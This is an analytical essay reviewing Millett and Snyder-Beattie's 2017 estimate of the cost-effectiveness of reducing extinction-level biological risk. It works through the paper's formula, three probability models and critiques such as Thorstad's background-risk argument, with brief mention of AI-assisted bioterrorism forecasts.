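# Millett and Snyder-Beattie's Cost-Effectiveness Estimate for Extinction-Level Biological Risk

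## What the paper asks and how its calculation works

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates the chance that a biological catastrophe will end humanity this century, and the cost of reducing that chance. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published it in the journal *Health Security* in August 2017, when both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. According to his professional biography, Millett had worked for over ten years on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Snyder-Beattie later headed the biosecurity programme of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that the paper had become the most-cited discussion of existential risk from biology.

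Millett and Snyder-Beattie use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, though they also count an irreversible collapse of civilization. They ask whether a government should spend its biosecurity money on attacks of a kind that has happened before or on a catastrophe that never has. They argue that the loss from extinction would be large enough that even a small reduction in its probability is worth paying for. They concede that sceptics have good reasons to call this spending a waste, since a disease could kill everyone only if it reached remote populations, overcame rare genetic resistance and evaded both detection and treatment. In their view, these obstacles make extinction improbable but not impossible. They offer their numbers as first guesses, useful for little more than comparing orders of magnitude.

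The approach follows Matheny (2007), who argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* that preventing a very improbable extinction could have a high expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability) because it would preserve all future human lives. Applying this argument to asteroids, Matheny estimated that a $1 billion deflection system would cost about $2.50 per life-year (one year lived by one person). Millett and Snyder-Beattie adopted this method, along with Matheny's assumption about the size of the future population and a $100,000 threshold for good value.

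### The formula and its inputs

The whole calculation rests on one expression:

Cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N is the expected number of events per century without it, and L is the number of life-years lost in each event. R is the relative risk reduction, the share of the existing risk that the programme removes. N × L is the expected loss over the century, and multiplying it by R gives the part the programme would prevent. Extinction can happen only once, so for extinction N is in effect a probability. An N of 0.02 means a 2% chance this century, and an R of 1% reduces that to 1.98%. The paper treats a life-year as equal to a quality-adjusted life-year, the unit in which health economists count a year of illness as less than a full year.

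Multiplying separate best guesses gives the right expected benefit only if the quantities vary independently. Thorstad objects that N and L are not independent, because a world with a high risk of extinction has a shorter expected future. A higher estimate of N should therefore come with a lower estimate of L.

**The cost, C.** The United States government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no study of how far such spending had lowered the chance of an attack or a pandemic. They instead used the World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012), which put the cost of raising disease control in developing countries to international standards at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year, or $190 billion to $340 billion over a century. They settled on $250 billion, reasoning that maintenance would cost less than the first five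 years but that the system would need occasional upgrades. The World Bank, by contrast, wrote the investment off over five years and concluded that similar spending would have to continue. This difference matters little to the estimate, because $250 billion is well within the range either way.

The scope of the programme is a bigger problem. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe it as bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimal standards, but the World Bank priced only the control of zoonotic diseases, which pass between animals and people, in 139 low- and middle-income countries. It assumed that these diseases account for 25% to 40% of the disease-control money that low-income countries need, and 15% to 30% in middle-income countries. It said that this share mattered most to the total and that "the least is known" about it. The World Bank's *Prevent Rather than Fight the Next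 Pandemic with a One Health Approach* (2022) gave a much higher estimate for prevention, $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a century. Using that figure for C would raise every price in the 2017 paper more than fourfold, but the ratio between any two prices would stay the same because C cancels.

**The reduction, R,** is 20% for ordinary attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie attribute the number to the World Bank, which they read as suggesting that better health systems would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. World Bank staff assumed 20% as the lowest of three scenarios (the others are 50% and 100%) to calculate a rate of return, and did not derive it from any record of outbreaks prevented. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then extend it to terrorism and warfare, arguing that rapid detection, social distancing and the capacity to treat symptoms help whatever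 the origin of an outbreak.

For extinction, they cut R to 1% because anyone who made a pathogen capable of causing it would probably have designed it to defeat medical countermeasures. They call this figure conservative, but it is a judgement that isn't based on a model. The cost per life-year is inversely proportional to R, so if the true figure were 0.1%, saving a life-year by preventing extinction would cost ten times as much.

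For ordinary attacks, the loss L is the number of deaths multiplied by 50, assuming that each victim loses 50 years of life. For extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie follow Matheny and suppose that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, which gives a loss of 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. The results table rounds this to 10^16, which makes the cost per life-year saved by preventing extinction look 60% higher than the text implies. The assumption of so long a future is the most disputed part of the calculation.

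### Where the ordinary categories come from

Millett and Snyder-Beattie sort biological threats into six loose categories of increasing severity: incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophes (around 100 million deaths) and existential risks. Historical data exist for the first three.

The paper uses "incidents" to mean biological crimes and acts of terrorism. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one of each per year. Many were hoaxes or threats. The crimes caused one death in total, and the only terrorist incident that killed anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. From this, Millett and Snyder-Beattie take one incident a year, and their table lists 1 to 10 deaths per incident. That range is generous, since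 the 66 cases caused six deaths, an average of about 0.1 each.

The events and disasters in the calculation come from biological warfare. Historians have recorded 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which a state used or may have used biological weapons, which is roughly a 20% chance per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halve this to 10% because many cases fell in great-power wars, which are infrequent. They also note that most cases predate the Biological Weapons Convention and involved countries that have since given up their programmes.

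Millett and Snyder-Beattie had very little data on the size of such attacks. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused a mean of 330 casualties each, and one of them set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Two outbreaks of suspected but unconfirmed military origin add a low figure of 66 deaths and a high figure of 17,000 cases (not deaths). They treat the low figures as typical of events, with a probability of 10% a year, and the high figures as typical of disasters, with a probability of 1% a year. Their table then gives a disaster 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, although the worst attack in the data killed an estimated 30,000. This also favours ordinary biosecurity, because with an upper limit of 30,000 deaths its lowest cost would be about $830,000 per life-year instead of $250,000.

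### The results

The table below gives the paper's results, with L converted to life-years throughout. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the chance of extinction in three ways: from a survey of conference participants, from a risk assessment of laboratory research, and by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

| Category | N (per century) | L (life-years per event) | R | Cost per life-year |
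|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 50–500 | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event | 10 | 5,000–50,000 | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 500,000–5 million | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, Model 1 (survey) | 0.0005–0.02 | 10^16 | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, Model 2 (laboratory research) | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10^16 | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, Model 3 (wars and attacks) | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10^16 | 1% | $18–$50 |

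The most favourable estimate in the disaster row is based on one disaster per century that kills 100,000 people. Each loses 50 years of life, for a total of 5 million life-years. The programme averts 20% of that loss, or 1 million life-years, at a cost of $250 billion, which is $250,000 per life-year.

The survey's upper figure for extinction is 2%, and a 2% chance of losing 10^16 life-years is an expected loss of 2 × 10^14. The programme averts 1% of that loss, which is 2 × 10^12, or 2 trillion life-years. Dividing its $250 billion cost by 2 trillion gives 12.5 cents per life-year. The programme therefore has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction. On the lowest estimate in the table, that chance is about 1 in 60 million, but the cost is still only $1,600 per life-year because so many life-years are at stake.

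The arithmetic is correct in every row of the table. The table also supports the paper's headline claim that reducing extinction risk is "at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity interventions", since the lowest ordinary cost, $250,000, is about 156 times the highest extinction cost, $1,600.

Whether these prices are good depends on what else the money could buy. According to the paper, anything under $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year typically counts as a reasonable health purchase in rich countries. England's threshold is lower. NICE, which decides which medicines the country's health service should pay for, now uses £25,000 to £35,000. The cost per quality-adjusted life-year is below both thresholds in every extinction row and above both in every ordinary row.

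Donors who can give to any cause have a stricter benchmark in the best global health charities. Thorstad puts these at about $100 per life-year, based on estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, lists costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, or $70 to $110 per life-year at 50 life-years per life. The survey and the extrapolation from wars and attacks both give costs below this benchmark. The laboratory estimate ranges from well below it to about 15 times as high. All three estimates assume that a life-year in the remote future is worth as much as one today, and the paper's discounted versions are far less favourable.

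### One programme and a missing row

Every row of the table assumes the same $250 billion of spending. Better laboratories, surveillance and hospitals would reduce incidents, disasters and extinction risk together, so the rows show different benefits of a single purchase, not separate options to choose between. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the same point in general terms while discussing *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a 2025 book chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. It argues that spending on pandemic preparedness lowers the probability of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level pandemics all at once, and concludes that this narrows the differences between interventions without settling which is best.

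Millett and Snyder-Beattie partly anticipate this. They say that their result does not depend on the $250 billion, because a cheaper programme that cut all the risks by similar proportions would leave the ranking unchanged. That is correct, but it does not cover programmes that cut some risks much more than others. Police work against would-be poisoners, one of their own examples of a cheaper measure, might prevent many incidents without reducing the risk of extinction. They answer that somebody could probably find equally cheap ways to reduce the extreme risks. That may be true, but the table contains no estimate for such a measure.

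The choice of rows matters more. The table has no row between a disaster with 100,000 deaths and human extinction, and none for natural pandemics short of extinction, which the World Bank's programme was meant to prevent. The omission fits Millett and Snyder-Beattie's interests. In a companion essay, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, they argue that "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk comes from human agency. But a programme that prevents natural pandemics deserves credit for that even if most catastrophic risk comes from elsewhere. The table also includes natural pandemics when it estimates extinction risk, since the low end of the survey estimate is the respondents' figure for extinction by a natural pandemic.

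The missing row can be roughly filled in with illustrative figures that do not come from the paper. If one natural pandemic per century killed 50 million people, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza, the loss at 50 life-years per death would be 2.5 billion life-years. The $250 billion programme would avert 20% of that loss, or 500 million life-years, at a cost of $500 per life-year.

The $500 figure is 500 times lower than the best ordinary row and well inside the extinction range. Other reasonable inputs change the figure but not the overall comparison. The World Bank's severe pandemic scenario, with 71 million deaths once in a hundred years, gives about $350. If the victims were mostly old and lost ten years each instead of 50, the $500 would become $2,500.

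Even these prices may be too high, because they leave out the economic losses from a pandemic. The World Bank estimated that a severe pandemic would cause $3 trillion in losses, or $30 billion a year on average, and calculated that spending $3.4 billion a year would pay for itself if it stopped one such pandemic in eight. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that it stops one in five. If the World Bank's loss estimate and this assumption are both right, the programme more than recovers its cost, even without counting the lives it saves.

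The claim of "at least 100 times" therefore holds in comparison with work against deliberate attacks on the scale of those since 1915, but not with biosecurity in general. Compared with $500 per life-year, work on extinction risk is 100 to 4,000 times cheaper on the survey estimate and 10 to 28 times cheaper on the extrapolation from wars and attacks. On the laboratory estimate, it ranges from 16 times cheaper to three times more expensive. Only the survey estimate supports the factor of 100, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the survey's answers "likely highly subjective and unreliable". Smallpox eradication, a standard public health measure, is another counterexample. They note in their closing pages that it cost roughly $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars and probably saved millions of lives. If it saved only one million, at 50 life-years each, it cost $30 per life-year.

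The $250 billion programme still looks like good value. On the lowest extinction estimate, it saves 160 million life-years by preventing extinction and another 500 million by preventing an ordinary pandemic, at a combined cost of about $380 per life-year. But with the missing row included, the table no longer supports a change of priorities, because somebody who cared only about the next influenza would fund the same clinics and laboratories. The two aims would lead to different choices about more specialized measures, several of which Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend: plans for mobilizing a whole economy against a worst-case outbreak, diagnostics that work on unknown pathogens, and a larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit then had three people and cost less than $1 million a year. The paper does not estimate a cost per life-year for any of them.

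## Three estimates of the chance of extinction

The estimates in the paper's table put the chance of extinction this century between about 1 in 600,000 and 2%, a 12,500-fold difference. They differ so much because Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no record of past extinctions to work from and used three unrelated methods instead.

### Model 1: a conference survey

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford answered an informal survey about eight kinds of disaster. They gave their best guess at the chance that each would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians for pandemics:

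| Largest pandemic of its kind | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |

They did not report how many people answered, although they plotted each answer as a dot. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and warned that many cognitive biases had probably affected the results. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that the survey did not adjust for response bias and that nobody had tested the respondents' calibration, which is whether events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are probably also more worried about extinction than most biologists.

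The paper gives a range of 0.05% to 2%. The lower figure is the median estimate for natural pandemics and the upper figure is the median for engineered ones, so they are not low and high estimates of the same risk. If both medians are right, the total risk is about 2%. The spread of individual answers about engineered pandemics would have given a true range.

The mix-up also affects the low-end cost of $5 per life-year. The paper's 1% risk reduction assumes a pathogen designed to defeat medicine, and natural pathogens are not designed. Using the 20% reduction for ordinary attacks instead lowers the cost to 25 cents per life-year.

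On the other hand, 0.05% is high for natural pandemics. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from the fossil record that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for natural extinction risks to be large. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he takes this record as evidence that the risk was below 1 in 2,000 per century, or 0.05%. The survey's median for natural pandemics alone equals that upper limit.

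### Model 2: laboratory accidents

In October 2014 the United States government paused federal funding for gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or enhanced properties. The National Institutes of Health then paid Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits of this work, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. From Gryphon's report, Millett and Snyder-Beattie took a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in an American laboratory would start a global pandemic. Their calculation has four steps:

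1. They double the chance to include deliberate misuse.
2. They multiply it by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic per year.
3. They assume that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end humanity, which gives 1.6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-7 per year.
4. Over a century, this becomes 1.6 × 10^-6 to 8 × 10^-5.

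The arithmetic is right, but the starting figure is based on little data. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quotes Gryphon's reasoning. Gryphon's analysts knew of no infections over 20 years among workers in about 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal influenza. They assumed that three had gone unreported, and calculated that a global pandemic might follow once every 750 to 5,000 years, a chance of 0.02% to 0.13% per year. The upper end of that range is close to Model 2's upper figure, but the lower end is ten times Model 2's lower figure.

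Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thinks that the true risk is higher. A worker who caught seasonal influenza in the laboratory would probably assume they caught it in the community, so the count of three infections may be too low. Gryphon also put the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic at 0.4%. Klotz cites another method that gives 10% to 30%, and estimates that Gryphon's figure is about 50 times too low.

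But laboratories that study more dangerous strains also take more precautions. Using Gryphon's numbers, Klotz calculated that ten laboratories working on modified bird influenza for ten years would pose a risk of about 0.0002% per year, a tenth of the lower figure in Model 2. Klotz's 50-fold correction would raise it to 0.009%, which is within Model 2's range. The range is therefore plausible, but it depends on guesses about unrecorded infections.

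The doubling for misuse is also less well supported than it looks. Gryphon's principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told government advisers that deliberate acts such as theft from a laboratory would match the risk from accidents if one such act secretly infected a member of the public every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much consideration as safety. This break-even calculation doesn't show that the two risks are equal. If such an infection happened every 20 years, misuse would be 2.5 to 10 times as dangerous as accidents.

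The step from pandemic to extinction matters most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 estimate for this step "somewhat arbitrary" but also "excessively conservative", and intend it to cover worst cases such as a permanent collapse of civilization. Thorstad objects that Gryphon's thousand-page report never mentions existential risk and models at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of the world's population. According to Casagrande's summary, which supports this objection, every combination of traits considered for modified influenza, with one exception, would pose less total risk than the 1918 virus.

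Thorstad is right that Gryphon's work doesn't support this step. But the step's absence from the report is weak evidence that the chance is zero, since the government had asked for advice on specific kinds of research. The chance would be 1 in 10,000 if 1 in 100 laboratory pandemics killed a billion people and 1 in 100 of those pandemics ended humanity. The second fraction matches the 2008 survey's medians for natural pandemics (0.05% for extinction against 5% for a billion deaths). For engineered pandemics, the survey's medians imply 1 in 5. No data in the paper rule out a chance of 1 in a million, which would make the cost 100 times higher.

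Model 2 also covers only one source of risk. It leaves out state weapons programmes and attackers who do not depend on a research laboratory, so it would underestimate the total risk even if it estimated that one source perfectly.

### Model 3: power laws for terrorism and war

A power law is a pattern in which the chance that an event exceeds a given size falls as a fixed power of that size:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^-a

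Here m is the size of the smallest event that the pattern covers, and a is the exponent. An event ten times as large is about three times as rare if a is 0.5, and ten times as rare if a is 1. Statisticians often report a + 1 instead of a, so a published exponent of 1.5 is 0.5 in this formula.

**Terrorism.** Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, fitted power laws to attacks around the world since 1968. For chemical and biological attacks, they found an exponent of 0.5 and a minimum size of one casualty. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use these values to calculate the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people as (5 × 10^9)^-0.5, or 1.4 × 10^-5. They assume one attack per year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^-6 per year, or 1.4 × 10^-4 per century.

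Clauset and colleagues had data on only 19 chemical and biological attacks. The largest was the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack in Tokyo, with 5,012 casualties, a figure they say is too high. They counted injuries together with deaths, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat the result as a distribution of deaths. According to Ord, all of the cult's chemical attacks together killed 22 people. Sarin is a chemical, so it cannot spread from person to person. Model 3 extends the pattern in these attacks to an event a million times larger than the largest of them.

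At that distance, changing the exponent by its standard error of 0.2 multiplies or divides the tail probability by 87. An exponent of 1 would reduce the probability from 1.4 × 10^-5 to 2 × 10^-10. That exponent is realistic, since Clauset and colleagues found 1.02 for casualties from all kinds of attacks in rich countries, and 1.38 for deaths from attacks worldwide that killed at least 12 people. Most of those attackers used bombs or guns, whose effects don't spread after the attack. A contagious disease could have a heavier tail, but there is too little data on such attacks to say.

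The frequency also doesn't match the minimum size. The formula treats every attack as harming at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents used to calculate the yearly rate killed anybody. Counting only that incident reduces the estimate 42-fold, to 3.4 × 10^-6 per century.

**War.** The exponent of 0.41 comes from the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman's study of wars between states from 1820 to 1997. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate that (5 × 10^9)^-0.41, or about 1 in 10,000, of all wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for so many deaths, and a 10% chance that extinction would follow. The result is 5 × 10^-7 per year, or 5 × 10^-5 per century.

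This time the error makes the estimate too low. Cederman (2001) fitted a line with both a slope and an intercept in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, an early draft of the study. Model 3 uses the slope but drops the intercept, which amounts to assuming that the smallest war kills one person. But the data contain only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, as Clauset (2019) explains in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. Setting the minimum war size, m, to 1,000 makes the estimate 17 times higher.

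Later work suggests a somewhat steeper slope. Clauset found an exponent of 0.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths (51 of the 95 wars in the data). With this fit, about 1 in 2,300 wars would kill 5 billion people, still four times the share in Model 3. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 from earlier studies. At 0.7, with the same minimum of 7,061 deaths, the estimate would be less than half the published one.

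The table shows what these changes do to the chance of extinction and, with the paper's other inputs unchanged, to the cost per life-year.

| Version of Model 3 | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, as published | 1.4 × 10^-4 | $18 |
| Terrorism, counting only the deadly incident | 3.4 × 10^-6 | $740 |
| Terrorism, exponent of 1 | 2 × 10^-9 | $1.25 million |
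| War, as published | 5 × 10^-5 | $50 |
| War, minimum of 1,000 deaths | 9 × 10^-4 | $2.80 |
| War, Clauset's fit | 2 × 10^-4 | $12 |

With an exponent of 1, preventing extinction by terrorists costs about as much per life-year as preventing an ordinary biological disaster. The war estimate is more reliable because it starts from more data, and its largest recorded event, the Second World War with 16.6 million battle deaths, is 300 times smaller than the event in the model, compared with a million times smaller for terrorism. Its weakest part is the 10% share assigned to biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie defend this share by noting that such weapons were a threat in every great-power war since 1900, but the weapons caused only a tiny part of the deaths in those wars.

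As in Model 1, the two ends of the published range are estimates of separate risks, here terrorism and war. Either could cause extinction, so the two figures should be added. The combined risk is 1.9 × 10^-4 per century, which gives a cost of $13 per life-year.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also conclude from power laws that most expected deaths come from rare catastrophes, so preventing the worst attacks may save the most lives. This follows when the exponent is below 1, because the average event size is then infinite and the largest events dominate any total. The data on wars meet this condition, but the worldwide data on deaths from terrorism, with an exponent of 1.38, do not.

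### Does uncertainty make the risk higher?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They argue that uncertainty about a very low estimate usually raises the expected risk, so it is no reason for comfort. The idea comes from earlier work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg.

Suppose a model estimates the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is 1 in 1,000. The expected risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate. An error in the other direction cannot offset this, because it can lower the risk by at most 1 in a million.

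The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which needs justification. If the risk were 1 in a billion when the model is wrong, the same uncertainty would slightly lower the expected risk. Thorstad points out that the probability of an existential catastrophe can be 10^-10 or 10^-20 as easily as 10^-5, and wants an argument before accepting one of the higher numbers. *Critical review of The Precipice* gives the poor record of past predictions that the world would end as another reason for caution.

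The argument is also much stronger for Models 2 and 3 than for Model 1. A 2% estimate can fall a long way, so doubts about the survey mostly lower it. Even so, the survey is hard to ignore completely. Someone who gave its 2% a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise trusted Models 2 and 3, would estimate about 0.2%. That is 14 times the highest published figure in those two models, and nearly all of it comes from the survey.

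Millett and Snyder-Beattie also defend Models 2 and 3 as conservative because the models use historical data. They think the main future danger is that technology could put advanced biological weapons within reach of many more people. They attribute to the astronomer Martin Rees an estimate of a 50% chance of human extinction, largely from such technologies, but leave views like this out of the models because they consider them too contentious.

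This is a fair point about using the past as a guide, but it does not make the numbers lower bounds. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list better vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance among developments that could reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude. The terrorism calculation is not conservative even about the past, because it overstates the historical rate of deadly attacks.

Readers had a similar exchange under Thorstad's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. Another replied that protective measures will improve too, and that past trends can still inform a forecast. This reader suggested, for example, comparing the number of laboratory accidents with the falling cost of sequencing DNA.

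### Later estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. His estimate for engineered pandemics is somewhat above the survey's 2%, but about 240 times the highest figure in Model 3 and at least 400 times any figure in Model 2.

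Thorstad uses this gap against Ord. In Part 12 of the *Exaggerating the risks* series, he concludes that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that their paper offers little credible support even for the lower numbers. In Part 13, he argues that Ord's evidence does not provide the missing support. Ord describes laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and Aum Shinrikyo's attacks. Sceptics accept that these happened but doubt that anybody will soon be able to make a pathogen that could end civilization.

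Some of Thorstad's arguments are weaker. Thorstad says nobody believes 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader answered that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier. Thorstad also says most experts are sceptical of Ord's estimate, but Part 13 cites few studies to support this, and they mostly concern present capabilities, so they are better evidence about the next few years than about 2100.

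Recent work on AI and biological risk mostly concerns catastrophes smaller than extinction. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the literature and concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, though the studies it covered were often speculative. AI models have improved greatly since then, so this conclusion is now mainly of historical interest. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that people still disagree about warnings that AI could help someone kill millions, partly because no such attack has happened.

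GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk in one scenario where AI helps many more science graduates produce a pathogen and plan an attack. The chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% per year, adding an expected 12,000 deaths per year. This works out at about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

An epidemic of that size would fall far short of causing extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that 1 in 10,000 laboratory pandemics would end humanity. If the same fraction applied to these epidemics, the 1.0% would become a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century, slightly above the top of Model 2's range. Nothing in GovAI's forecast supports choosing that fraction over a much smaller one.

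## How much future a prevented extinction saves

Every extinction estimate in the paper assumes that extinction would cause the loss of 10^16 life-years, or 10 billion people living for a million years. Preventing a biological catastrophe saves that much only if nothing else ends humanity soon afterwards. Thorstad's main criticism in *Three mistakes* is that the calculation leaves out background risk, which is the extinction risk that remains now and in later centuries whatever the programme achieves.

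### Adding background risk

Thorstad keeps the $250 billion programme and the population of 10 billion, which lives 10^12 life-years per century. He adds r, the total risk of extinction per century, and b, the part of r that comes from biology. If r never changes and humanity avoids extinction now, it can expect to survive for about 1/r centuries. That is five centuries if r is 20% and 100 centuries if r is 1%.

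Cutting biological risk by 1% lowers the total risk by 0.01b. The number of life-years gained depends on how long the cut lasts:

Cut in this century only: 10^12 × 0.01b / r

Cut in every century: about 10^12 × 0.01b / r²

The one-century formula multiplies the chance that the programme saves humanity, 0.01b, by the life-years that survivors can expect, 10^12 / r. A lasting cut in risk is worth 1/r times as much because it protects people again in each later century.

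In Model 3, which extrapolates from wars and attacks, the upper figure for b is 0.00014, so the programme has a 1.4 in a million chance of preventing extinction. If the total risk is 20%, survivors can expect 5 × 10^12 life-years, and the expected gain is 7 million life-years at about $36,000 each. If 10^16 life-years are at stake, the expected gain is 14 billion life-years at $18 each.

Thorstad's revised costs per life-year are:

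| Model | Published | r = 20%, every century | r = 20%, this century | r = 1%, every century | r = 1%, this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (survey) | $0.125–$5 | $50–$200 | $250–$1,000 | $0.25–$0.50 | $13–$50 |
| 2 (laboratories) | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $30–$1,500 | $3,000–$150,000 |
| 3 (wars and attacks) | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 |

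With a one-century cut, only the survey model at 1% risk beats the $100 benchmark for global health charities.

The Model 1 row contains two mistakes. In the July 2023 working paper of his article, which *Ethics* accepted, Thorstad gives the survey's lower bound as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. The upper costs in that row should therefore be ten times higher: $2,000 and $10,000 at 20% risk, and $5 and $500 at 1%. The $13 figure also assumes a biological risk of 2% within a total risk of 1%, which Thorstad rules out in a footnote. Capping the biological risk at 1% gives $25. Both corrections raise the cost, so they strengthen his argument.

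A more serious problem is the combination of r and b. For a one-century cut, the formula simplifies to:

Cost per life-year = $25 × r / b

The cost therefore depends on biology's share of the total risk. Thorstad takes his 20% from pessimists, citing Ord's estimate of one in six and the 2008 survey's median of 19%. But those pessimists also think biology is a large part of the danger. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is a fifth of his total, which gives $125 per life-year. The survey's 2% for biology, out of 19%, gives about $240. The cost is $35,000 or more only for someone who thinks extinction is quite likely this century but almost certain not to come from biology.

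Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already published costs this high, but theirs came from discounting future costs and benefits by 1% a year. At that rate, Model 3 gave $110,000 to $310,000 per life-year, about three times Thorstad's figures for a 20% risk and a cut in risk that lasts one century.

### What the published figure assumes about later centuries

Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their $250 billion as the price of "1 century's worth of global protection", and their N is the risk in one century. Thorstad, however, writes that they value a 1% cut in biological risk across all time periods.

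Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10^16 life-years is also consistent with a risk reduction that lasts only one century, provided that the total extinction risk afterwards is 1 in 10,000 per century. Humanity would then survive for another 10,000 centuries on average, with 10^12 life-years in each. Thorstad's lasting reduction, with risk at 1% per century, gives the same costs per life-year by coincidence, because 1/0.01² is also 10,000. The underlying disagreement is about how high the risk will be in later centuries.

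A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century is close to what humanity would face from nature alone. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated an upper limit on natural risk from how long humans have survived. At a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they consider a rate that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

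Other species give similar results. Fossil estimates of extinction risk for mammals include about 1 in 5,600 and 1 in 25,000 per century, and the median human-like species lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Estimates based on humanity's own survival may be biased, because only a species that survived can study its own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found it mattered little unless intelligent observers had almost no chance of appearing early.

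The record puts no upper limit on human-made risk, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Early humans never faced nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. They conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. The 10^16 figure therefore holds only if later generations remove nearly all the risk that humans create.

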